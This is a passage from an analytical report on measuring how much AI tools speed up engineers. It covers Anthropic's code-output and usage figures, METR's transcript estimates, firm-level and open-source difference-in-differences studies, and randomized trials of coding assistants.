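| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The three estimates are within 6% of one another at eightfold output, but at 45-fold output the highest is more than three times the lowest, even before accounting for doubts about the quality of the code. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how much time its staff now spend coding. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5, 45-fold output would require coding to be about 550 times faster than before and take up only 4% of researchers' time, which seems implausible.

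Kwa also considers that AI may speed up routine code more than important code, which lowers the estimated acceleration for eightfold output to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. The larger problem is that AI uses more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial with open-source developers, participants wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold growth to 4.4-fold and the estimated acceleration to about twofold.

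But longer code probably doesn't explain most of the increase. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa thinks the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones. His central estimate is a speedup of about 2.5 times. The true figure could be higher, because his calculations leave out AI's help with work other than coding. If that work went even 1.3 times faster, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

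His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a twofold acceleration is plausible, but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has very little value, engineers produce only about 2.7 times as much useful code. Kwa's simplest formula would then give a 1.6-fold acceleration. Neither had data from Anthropic on the length or value of the code. The eightfold figure is strong evidence that AI makes the company's staff faster, but it isn't enough to determine whether they are 1.6 or three times as fast.

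### What usage logs add

Code counts cover only the code that engineers merge. Usage logs also record the work that led to it, including how long the AI worked on its own and how often a person had to step in. They cover experiments and failed attempts that never reach the codebase.

The amount of use is a poor measure of output. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Code per engineer grew about 18-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Even allowing for growth in staff, usage probably grew several times faster than merged code. Some of the extra use went into experiments and training data, which may be just as valuable as the code, but that value can't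 be measured from the volume of use alone.

Hours of AI work are also hard to interpret. Business Today reports that Claude's agents worked more hours than Anthropic's staff for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct themselves were working six times as many hours as those employees. But agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes this waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours per human hour.

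The logs are more useful for finding the extra work that AI creates, the r in the formula above. Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring. These shares can't go straight into the formula because they are of sessions rather than the working week, but they show that this kind of work is growing. Inc. Russia also reports that technical staff spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Anthropic attributes the extra meetings to the importance of trust and accountability between people, which AI does not speed up.

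### How often Claude succeeds

Anthropic found that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. By May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like.

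A higher success rate can save a lot of time. Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand, and directing and checking an AI's attempt takes an engineer one hour. If the attempt fails, the engineer has to do the whole task by hand. With a 26% success rate, the task takes 8.4 hours on average, a speedup of about 1.2. With a 76% success rate, it takes 3.4 hours, a speedup of about 2.9. The speedup also depends on how long the directing and checking take. If they took five hours instead of one, the speedup at 76% would be only about 1.4.

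Another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, meaning that Claude clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. This is quick enough to apply to a very large number of sessions, but the judge may miss problems that emerge later, such as a bug the engineer finds the following week. It may also mistake a user who gives up without complaining for a satisfied one. METR ran into both problems when it used a model to judge its own staff's sessions.

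A company can check the model's judgments about simpler facts against automatic records. In its research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that more than 90% of the sessions a model labeled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But this agreement is little evidence of whether the changes were any good.

Shifts in what people ask for can also change the success rate. Anthropic warns that changes in workload cause short-term fluctuations. Over longer periods, users may learn which open-ended problems suit Claude and bring it more of them, which would raise the rate even with the same model. They may also trust a better model with harder problems, which would lower it. A rise of 50 percentage points in six months is so large that better models probably account for much of it.

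### Choosing the next step

Success rates measure how well Claude does what someone asks. Anthropic also wanted to know whether Claude could help decide what to do, since a researcher can lose hours following the wrong lead. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher went in an unproductive direction before returning to a useful one.

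For each moment, Anthropic showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, and it warns that the comparison is not like for like. The results therefore do not mean that the model has better judgment than the company's researchers. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

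If every decision were one of these two kinds and one in ten were a detour, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better than the researcher's choice about 24% of the time. It would be better half the time only if more than two thirds of the decisions were detours.

The judge's hindsight probably widens the gap between the two results. The judge knew how the researcher's choice turned out, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion. Almost any alternative could look attractive if the researcher's choice had failed, while even an equally good alternative had no results to support it if the researcher's choice had worked.

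The selection matters less for comparing one model with another, because every model faced the same moments. But each percentage could be off by about eight points by chance, so the rise from 51% to 64% is only moderately strong evidence of better judgment. Converting that rise into time saved would also require knowing how many hours the detours took and whether researchers would recognize a better suggestion, and Anthropic reports neither.

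### Estimating time saved from transcripts

The most direct way to estimate time saved from usage logs is to estimate how long each recorded task would have taken without AI and compare that with the time it took with AI. Anthropic did this for 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, its general chat service. Claude read each transcript and estimated how many hours a competent professional would need for the task. It also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, based on factors such as the number of messages and realistic reading and typing speeds.

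By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%, a roughly fivefold speedup. In an extreme case, users developed teaching curricula in 11 minutes, which Claude estimated would normally take four and a half hours.

Anthropic tested the method in two ways. Claude gave similar estimates when the question was reworded, which shows that its estimates are consistent but not that they are right. Anthropic then had Claude estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description, yet it ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own forecasts did (a rank correlation of 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers). Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and its estimates were too high overall.

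This second test checked only the estimates of time without AI. The time people spend with AI is at least as uncertain, because a chat transcript doesn't show what the user does afterwards. If someone spends 17 minutes in the chat on a task that would take 84 minutes without AI, the speedup looks fivefold, but another 25 minutes of checking and correcting the result would reduce it to twofold. Anthropic gives this unrecorded time as a reason its figure may be too high, and notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings.

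METR (2026) applied a similar method to the kind of work that AI companies do. It had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output. The model was supposed to exclude failed or abandoned work, agent setup, and fixes for trivial bugs that the AI had introduced. METR measured the time staff actually spent by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed a message. It counted each window only once, even if the person was working with several agents.

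The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. The employee with the highest figure kept more than two main agents running on average and used Claude Code for over 11 hours on a typical active day. Running several agents at once may produce a real speedup, which studies that have people do one task at a time would miss. But the additional tasks may be less valuable.

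METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates. The two were usually within a factor of two or three of each other, which is accurate enough to tell a small speedup from a hundredfold one, but not a twofold speedup from a fourfold one. The model's estimate was usually higher, perhaps partly because staff specialize in their kind of work and would finish it faster than a generic experienced engineer. When METR asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made their day's tasks, every answer was lower than the estimate from the transcripts. METR concludes that the results are a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff had become.

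### Tasks that suit AI

Transcripts leave out the work people do without AI, which is not a random sample of their work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed and interviewed its own staff and found that they tended to give Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, repetitive or of low importance. They kept most high-level design for themselves. One engineer did not bother to use Claude for anything likely to take less than ten minutes. The transcripts therefore largely cover tasks on which people expected AI to save time.

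A time savings factor overstates the whole-day gain most for people who use AI for only a small part of the day. The METR employee with the lowest factor, 2.1, used Claude Code for only about 1.3 hours on an active day. In an eight-hour day, with no gain on other tasks, that employee would get about 1.2 times as much work done.

METR gives a similar example, in which a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a fourfold speedup and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours, 16 of coding and four of meetings, so METR calculates that the researcher is 2.5 times as productive. For someone who spent half the day coding before using AI, Amdahl's law gives a gain of only 1.6 times from the same coding speedup.

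The two results differ because they cover different sets of tasks. The Amdahl's law calculation uses the old day, whose four hours of coding now take one hour. METR's calculation uses the new day, which contains four times as much coding. Without AI, a person would be unlikely to spend 16 hours on coding for every four hours of meetings, so the 2.5 figure includes tasks that might never have been worth doing by hand.

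### Work that would not have been done otherwise

METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they would have chosen without AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they now choose would have taken without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth with AI, which is usually what a company or regulator wants to know.

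Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests that take an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but does not help with documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests.

- The old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%.
- The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%.
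- If the value of the day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

The uplift in value falls between the uplifts on old and new tasks because the engineer benefits from shifting toward pull requests, but each additional one is worth less. The gap between the old-task and new-task uplifts widens as AI's advantage grows. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplifts are 67% on old tasks, 200% on new tasks and 124% in value.

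Estimates from transcripts measure uplift on new tasks, because transcripts contain only what people chose to do once they had AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that these estimates can exceed the true gain by any factor when people do a lot of work that they would never have done by hand. The paper calls such work "Cadillac tasks". One author began building personal apps once AI could produce a working one in minutes. Each app might have taken months without AI, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him.

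In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and exploratory projects. In the company's usage data, 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were fixes for small annoyances that people would usually put off. At METR, one employee reviewed eight pull requests and judged that the equivalent of three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. The employee estimated that, without AI, these would have taken about 47% of the time needed for all eight.

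If that proportion held for all of someone's work and the extra work had no value, an apparent sixfold speedup would shrink to about 3.2 times. That correction is too severe, because people presumably get some value from the extra work. Kwa suggests a way to set a minimum for that value. If AI makes people at most 25 times faster at a task and they still think it worth doing, the result must be worth at least 1/25 as much, per hour it would take by hand, as the code they would otherwise have written.

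This kind of substitution also affects Anthropic's attempt to extend its conversation study to the whole economy. The company matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs, and assumed that the time savings applied to the whole task. But an O*NET task can be as broad as preparing reports, memos and letters. If people ask Claude for the memos it can write fastest, a fivefold speedup on those memos is weak evidence of the speedup on the rest. METR therefore thinks Anthropic probably overestimated the effect on productivity.

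People seem to distinguish speed from value when asked about both. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median reported effect of AI was to make their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value. The sample was not representative, and METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate.

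METR had expected a larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI, even if the other 36 hours went no faster and the website hardly mattered.

The ordering of the three uplifts assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work to produce the most value. But they may use AI because it is fun or because their employer encourages it, in which case the gain in value can fall below even the uplift on old tasks. They may also spend time on tasks that help only later, such as learning to work with agents or building a tool that makes next month's experiments faster. A log from the first month would record the hours but not most of the benefit.

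## Confounding, and study designs that reduce it

A company's usage data can be accurate in every detail and still give the wrong answer about uplift, because people who use AI a lot differ from people who don't. The gap in output between the two groups has two parts:

observed gap = effect of AI on its users + selection bias

Selection bias is how much more AI users would have produced than non-users if nobody had used AI. A simple comparison of the two groups overstates AI's effect on users' output when this bias is positive and understates it when the bias is negative.

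The same equation in more detail, where Y₁ is a person's output with AI and Y₀ is that person's output without it, is:

mean Y₁ of users − mean Y₀ of non-users = (mean Y₁ of users − mean Y₀ of users) + (mean Y₀ of users − mean Y₀ of non-users)

A company's records contain both averages on the left. The users' average output without AI, which appears in both brackets on the right, is a counterfactual that nobody can observe. Collecting more records makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't show how much of the gap belongs to each bracket. A randomized trial makes the second bracket zero on average. Without a trial, researchers have to estimate that bracket.

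### A factor of two that shrinks to 1.2

Suppose that before a company introduced an AI tool, its future heavy users each merged 24 changes a month and its future light users each merged 14. Now they merge 30 and 15. Comparing only the current figures makes AI seem to double output, because it leaves out the large lead the heavy users already had.

Difference-in-differences uses the change in one group to estimate what would have happened to the other. The light users went from 14 to 15 changes a month, so the heavy users would presumably have gone from 24 to 25 without the tool. They reached 30 instead, a gain of five changes a month, or a factor of 1.2. The other ten changes in the 15-change gap between the groups are selection bias.

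The result in this example depends on some assumptions. If the general trend raised output by a percentage rather than a fixed number of changes, the heavy users would have reached 25.7 from the trend alone, and the factor is 1.17. The light users also had the tool. If it caused their one extra change, the heavy users would have stayed at 24 without it, and the factor is 1.25.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount if neither had used the tool. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the groups, such as skill or seniority, but not a change that affects only one group at about the time it adopts the tool. Suppose the heavy users' output had already risen from 20 to 24 in the period before the tool arrived, while the light users' output stayed at 14. If that trend had continued, the heavy users would have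 reached 28 without AI, and the tool's effect would be a factor of only 1.07.

Researchers therefore check whether the groups moved together before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven, because the groups may diverge at adoption for some other reason. For example, an engineer about to start a big coding project has a good reason to install a coding tool that week, and would have merged more code in the following month with or without it.

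Comparing changes over time does little to reduce confounding if people are grouped by what they did later. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports figures from LinearB, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. Developers who used AI on at least 75% of their coding days merged 96% more changes than a year earlier, while those who worked without AI merged 3.6% fewer. Dividing the first group's growth ratio (1.96) by the second's (0.964) gives a factor of about two. But someone who returned from management to full-time coding could easily end up in the first group, and someone who moved the other way could end up in the second. ETN cautions that the figures alone don't prove that AI caused the whole difference.

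### Confounders inside an AI company

Many things change at a fast-growing AI company besides its models. The table lists the most likely confounders and how each would distort an estimate of AI's effect.

| Confounder | How it affects output | Error in the estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | Newcomers merge little at first and more once they know the codebase | Too low while hiring speeds up, too high as the newcomers settle in |
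| More computing power | Researchers run more experiments and write more code for them | Too high |
| Better tooling | Faster builds and tests let engineers merge more | Too high |
| Changed projects | Code grows faster in new projects than in mature ones | Too high if staff move to new projects, too low if they move to mature ones |
| Able staff adopting first | The users would have produced more anyway | Too high |
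| Easy tasks going to AI | Tasks done with AI would have been quick by hand | Too high |

New hires can have a large effect on average output per engineer. O'Reilly reports that pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% at Anthropic while its engineering organisation was growing. If there were no newcomers at the start, but by the end they made up a fifth of the engineers and each merged half as many pull requests as their established colleagues, the established engineers' output would have risen by 86%. If the newcomers caught up over the next year, the average would rise by another 11% without any improvement in AI.

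Companies, like individual engineers, choose which work to give AI. Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams, says many organisations use AI for bug backlogs and maintenance rather than important new features.

Difference-in-differences removes some of these confounders. Differences in ability cancel out if they are constant over time. The effects of more computing power and better tooling cancel out if both groups benefit equally, but not if heavy users are concentrated in the teams that get the most computing power.

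A harder problem is that an AI company soon has no employees left who don't use AI. It can then compare heavier users with lighter ones, but this measures only the effect of additional use. It could also compare the present with the past, as Anthropic did when it reported eight times as much code per engineer. That comparison has no control group, so it includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company.

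### Staggered adoption at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) avoided the shortage of non-users by comparing whole firms. They used Jellyfish data on 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, involving about 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They could follow a piece of work from the first code to release, and see when each firm began using GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

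The firms adopted these tools at different times. If one firm adopted in June and another in December, the second can serve as a control for the first until December. Repeating this comparison across hundreds of firms gives a staggered difference-in-differences design. It assumes that, without AI, outcomes at early, late and non-adopting firms would have followed similar trends.

Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by describing how companies buy software. A firm has to gather information, get security and legal approval, and usually run a small pilot, and the time this takes varies for reasons that plausibly have little to do with the firm's growth. Delays in legal approval are a better source of variation than an engineer's own decision to use AI. But management quality could still confound the comparison, because well-managed firms may both approve tools faster and improve faster.

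The study separates coding agents from AI assistants, which only suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions in a chat.

| Outcome | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | Small increase (not significant) | Small increase (not significant) |

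The last row is based on data from Jira, a program teams use to track work. Firms close a Jira issue when its code goes into use, and an "epic" when a whole feature or project is finished. For agents, the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. Agents may therefore have raised output somewhat, but by less than half as much as they raised the amount of code.

Teams could also have completed the same number of issues while making each one bigger. To check this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI.

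They found no significant change in employment either. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in its number of engineers. The study might therefore not have detected a 10% fall in the number of engineers, which would raise output per engineer by 11% if the firm's output stayed the same.

### Where the extra code got stuck

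Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and output to code review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that after firms adopted agents, the average time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) adds that the share of pull requests that human reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled, and that comments per pull request rose by 35%. The number of pull requests also rose by 23%, which implies about two thirds more comments in total. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by only 14%.

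AI took over little of this work. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used some AI system for code review, but AI wrote only 23% of the review comments and took part in 10.8% of the pull requests. Agents' code also seems harder to get through review, judging by LinearB's data. According to ETN, agents' changes waited more than five times as long for a reviewer as other changes. Even the best-performing organisations merged only 79% of agents' changes within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's changes.

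A delay of three and a half days in merging each change does not necessarily reduce output, because firms can still finish as many changes per month. Review holds output down only if reviewers have no time for more changes or reject more of them. The extra comments and corrections suggest that both happened, but the study can't show how much more firms would have produced with more reviewers. Jellyfish offers other explanations for the missing output, including that teams spent the time they saved on testing or fixing old problems in the code, which would be valuable but wouldn't add features.

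The effect on people who use agents is probably larger than the table suggests, for two reasons. Chen and Stratton date adoption by firm, so their estimates average over employees who use the tools and employees who don't. If agents doubled the output of a quarter of a firm's engineers and did nothing for the others, the firm's output would rise by only 25%. The study period also ends in March 2026, so it includes only a few months with the much better models released in late 2025.

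Extending the study period makes comparison harder, because 95% of the firms had adopted agents by March 2026, leaving few without them to compare against. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that Chen and Stratton updated their paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026, covering 445 million events at 655 firms. The estimates above are from the paper's earlier August version.

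In a simpler comparison of Jellyfish data, Jellyfish (2026) reports that companies in the top quarter for AI adoption merged twice as many pull requests as low adopters over three months, whereas Chen and Stratton found an increase of 23%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the first compares heavy with light use and the second compares firms before and after adoption. But part of the difference is probably selection bias, since companies with fast-moving engineering teams are also likely to be keen on AI.

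### Cursor in open-source projects

A gain can also disappear over time, which a study of one short period would miss. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers found the projects by searching GitHub for Cursor configuration files, and took the date of a project's first such file as its date of adoption.

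The researchers then built a control group by propensity score matching. They estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and monthly activity, and matched each adopter with three projects that had a similar probability and used the same programming language. Two projects that were equally active in July could get different probabilities if one was growing and the other shrinking. The control group contained 1,380 projects, fewer than three per adopter, because some projects matched several adopters.

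To estimate the effect of Cursor, the researchers fitted a model using only the months in which a project had not adopted it. The model included each project's usual level of activity, changes common to all projects in a given month, and factors such as the size of the codebase. The researchers used the model to predict what each adopter would have done without Cursor, then subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome. Older methods can use projects that have already adopted as controls for later adopters, which gives biased results if the effect on those earlier adopters is still changing.

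Adopters added about 29% more lines of code on average, with no significant change in commits. But nearly all of the gain came in the first two months. In the first month, commits rose by 55% and lines of code rose three- to fivefold. In the second month, commits rose by 15%. After that, neither differed significantly from what the model predicted. Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to understand, rose by 42% and stayed high. Warnings from software that checks code for likely faults rose by 30%.

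The messier code may have slowed the projects down, but it doesn't explain the whole decline. By the researchers' estimates, a 42% increase in complexity would reduce the number of lines added by about 22%, and complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel out the gain from Cursor. They think many developers also became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it.

They found some support for this, because the speed gain persisted in months when developers changed their Cursor configuration. Those changes suggest that the developers were still using Cursor. However, anyone who edits the configuration is already working on the project that month, so these months would look busier than average even if Cursor had no effect.

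These results may not apply to an AI company in 2026, because volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees and the models have improved greatly since the study. Many projects in both groups may also have used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice rather than the effect of having any AI. But the study shows how much the date of measurement can matter, since the large speedup in the first month was gone by the third.

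### Busy weeks and placebo tools

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 individual developers instead of firms or projects. They combined the developers' public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. Their main concern was activity bias, people's tendency to take up a new tool when they are unusually busy.

They therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had submitted a pull request on the equivalent date one year earlier, so that both were in an active period. Developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately, and those who truly weren't may have been losing interest in coding. A control group from the year before is less exposed to both problems.

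The researchers also applied the same method to two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs on different machines). Activity jumped when developers adopted either tool, which shows that activity bias is real, but most of the increase soon faded. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect, and Docker's effect was 23% after about half a year.

Over the same period, AI agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109%. Docker may really make developers more productive, but even if its entire estimated effect were bias, subtracting it would still leave an 86% increase in commits from the agents.

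As in the study of firms, the gains were smaller for measures closer to finished software. The agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. Adding the effect of earlier autocomplete tools brings the increase in releases to about 30%. This matches the figure Burn-Murdoch published in the Financial Times, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

A 109% increase in commits is still hard to reconcile with the 20% that Chen and Stratton found. The results differ partly because one study covers people who chose to use agents and the other covers everyone at a firm. Demirer and colleagues also average each person's percentage gain. If one developer goes from one commit to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. In their data, the gain was 217% for the least active quarter of developers and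 62% for the most active. The 62% figure is probably the better guide to full-time engineers at an AI company.

The average also depends on who adopts which tool. Claude Code was associated with a 199% increase in commits and GitHub's own agent with a 43% increase. Claude Code may be the better tool, but its users work mainly from the command line and may be more skilled. The researchers could not separate the two explanations.

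### Natural experiments within one company

A single AI developer can't compare hundreds of firms, but it could study natural experiments, in which its employees' access to AI changes for reasons unrelated to their work.

The most promising design is probably staggered internal access. Suppose a company opens a new model to half of its teams three weeks before the others because it doesn't yet have enough chips to serve everyone. It could then compare how much output changed in each half. This works only if the order in which teams get access has little to do with how much they stand to gain. Managers would be tempted to give the model first to the teams with the most urgent work, whose output would be rising anyway. If the company chose the order at random, it would have a randomized trial at almost no extra cost.

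However, the teams that wait would still have the previous model. If the previous model makes people twice as fast as they would be without AI and the new one makes them 2.4 times as fast, the comparison will show a speedup of only 1.2 times.

Outages take AI away completely, and nobody chooses when they happen, but they tend to exaggerate AI's effect. If an engineer normally merges five changes in an afternoon and merges one while the model is down, AI will appear to make the engineer five times as fast. But if the engineer merges three of the four missing changes the next day, the outage reduced output by only one change. People who have organised their work around agents may also be slower during an outage than if they had never had AI, because they have to work by hand in a codebase they haven't read closely. Outages caused by heavy use will tend to fall on the busiest days.

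Companies can also look for a jump in output after a better model launches. Demirer and colleagues did this with developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Claude Code's effect on their commits declined and then levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, which used the same model throughout, showed no such rise. This is good evidence that the later gain came from the model rather than from practice.

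The evidence would be weaker at the company that built the model, because other things there could change output in the same week as the launch. Its researchers may have been working towards the launch for months, and afterwards they move on to new projects, often with newly available computing power. Engineers who know that a better model is coming may also save difficult tasks for it.

### Spillovers between colleagues

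Comparisons within one company are also less reliable because one person's use of AI affects other people's work. Difference-in-differences attributes any change in the control group to the general trend. If AI causes part of that change, the estimate is wrong.

For example, suppose AI makes its users 20% more productive, and the tools they build with it make their colleagues 10% more productive. Comparing the users with their colleagues, who serve as the control group, gives 1.2 / 1.1, a gain of only 9%, although both groups benefit. If instead the users submit so much code that their colleagues spend more time reviewing it and get 10% less of their own work done, the comparison gives 1.2 / 0.9, a gain of 33%. This is higher than the users' true gain of 20% because the control group has become less productive. If the two groups are the same size, the company is only 5% more productive overall.

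Chen and Stratton's findings on review make the second case realistic. Their own design avoids most of this problem because the same firm employs the people who write the extra code and those who review it. A single company could similarly give access to whole teams rather than individuals, so most spillovers would stay within a team. But it would then be comparing perhaps 20 teams instead of 500 people, and differences between teams could easily hide a moderate effect. Teams that share a codebase or a computing cluster would also still affect one another.

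An outage or a company-wide launch affects everyone at once, so there is no control group for spillovers between colleagues to contaminate. But without a control group, the company has to assume that nothing else changed.

### How such estimates compare with trials

Researchers can test observational methods by checking whether they reproduce the results of a randomized trial. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work Demonstration, a job-training program that assigned places at random. He kept the trainees but replaced the trial's control group with people from other data sources, then applied the best statistical methods of the time. According to *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025), he concluded that these methods could not systematically reproduce the trial's results.

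Newer methods can do much better on the same data. In a commonly used part of the trial's sample, 185 trainees earned on average $1,794 more in 1978 than the 260 people in the control group. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) replaces the control group with 15,992 people from a general population survey, weighted so that as a group they match the trainees in age, education, previous earnings and other characteristics. Two ways of calculating the weights give estimated effects of $1,571 and $1,713, both close to the trial's $1,794.

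This success is less impressive than it looks. The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from $479 to $3,110, so estimates far from $1,794 would also have been compatible with it. The benchmark also depends on which trial participants are included. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) lists $886 for LaLonde's sample, and $1,794 and $2,748 for two others. Later researchers also knew which answer they were trying to reproduce. A company that has only its logs would get different estimates from different methods, with no trial to show which was closest.

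*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), a review of the four decades since LaLonde's study, is more favorable to observational methods than he was. It concludes that they can sometimes match the results of trials, and that researchers now have better tools for judging when they will. It also finds that estimates are more robust when the groups overlap, meaning that each group contains people similar to those in the other. Later researchers could search almost 16,000 survey respondents for people like LaLonde's trainees. A company where nearly every researcher uses AI all day has hardly anyone to compare them with, and better statistical methods can't make up for that.

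Detailed records are not enough to remove confounding either. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) analysed 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook that randomly assigned who could see an ad. They then tried to recover the results from observational data alone, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. One method matched people who saw the ad with similar people who didn't. The other, double machine learning, used flexible models to predict who would see the ad and how people would behave, in order to remove the influence of users' characteristics.

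Neither method performed well. Both used the same data, but for outcomes at three stages on the way to a purchase, the median estimated effect was 83%, 58% and 24% with machine learning and 173%, 176% and 64% with matching. These gaps mean that at least one method must have been far off at every stage.

The difficulty is that Facebook's software uses complex and changing rules to pick who sees each ad. AI companies face a similar problem with their own staff. An engineer may give Claude a task after judging that Claude does that kind of task well. The logs don't record that judgment, and the engineer's seniority, past output and team would not reveal it. Chen and Stratton's estimates are more credible in this respect, because they depend on when a firm approved a tool and not on which tasks its engineers chose to give it.

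A company that can run only a small trial could combine the trial data with its logs. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* proposes a method that gives the observational data a weight between zero (only the trial is used) and one (only the observational data is used). The method chooses the weight by testing different values on held-out parts of the trial. The logs can then make the estimate more precise if they agree with the trial, and get little weight if they don't.

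For AI coding tools, the closest comparison with trials is for autocomplete. Field experiments found that it raised developers' productivity by about 26%, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that it raised commits by 36% in the same period. They regard this as support for their method, but their estimate for pull requests is only 11%, so the agreement depends on which outcome is compared. They have no similar check for agents, where their estimates are much larger. METR's early 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down.

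## What randomized trials found and why they became harder to run

The early trials of AI coding tools had opposite results. Developers at three large companies completed more work with autocomplete, while the experienced open-source developers in METR's trial took longer with AI. The trials had different participants and tools, and they also measured different outcomes.

### Field experiments at three companies

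*The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2024) analysed field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large, unnamed third company. The companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as people typed. Using the companies' own records, the paper found that using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by about 26%. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%.

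The trials randomized access to the tool but not its use, so the researchers had to adjust for people who had access and ignored it. Suppose 60% of the developers with access use the tool, nobody in the control group does, and the group with access completes 15% more pull requests than the control group. If access has no effect on people who ignore the tool, the effect on those who use it is 15% / 0.6, or 25%.

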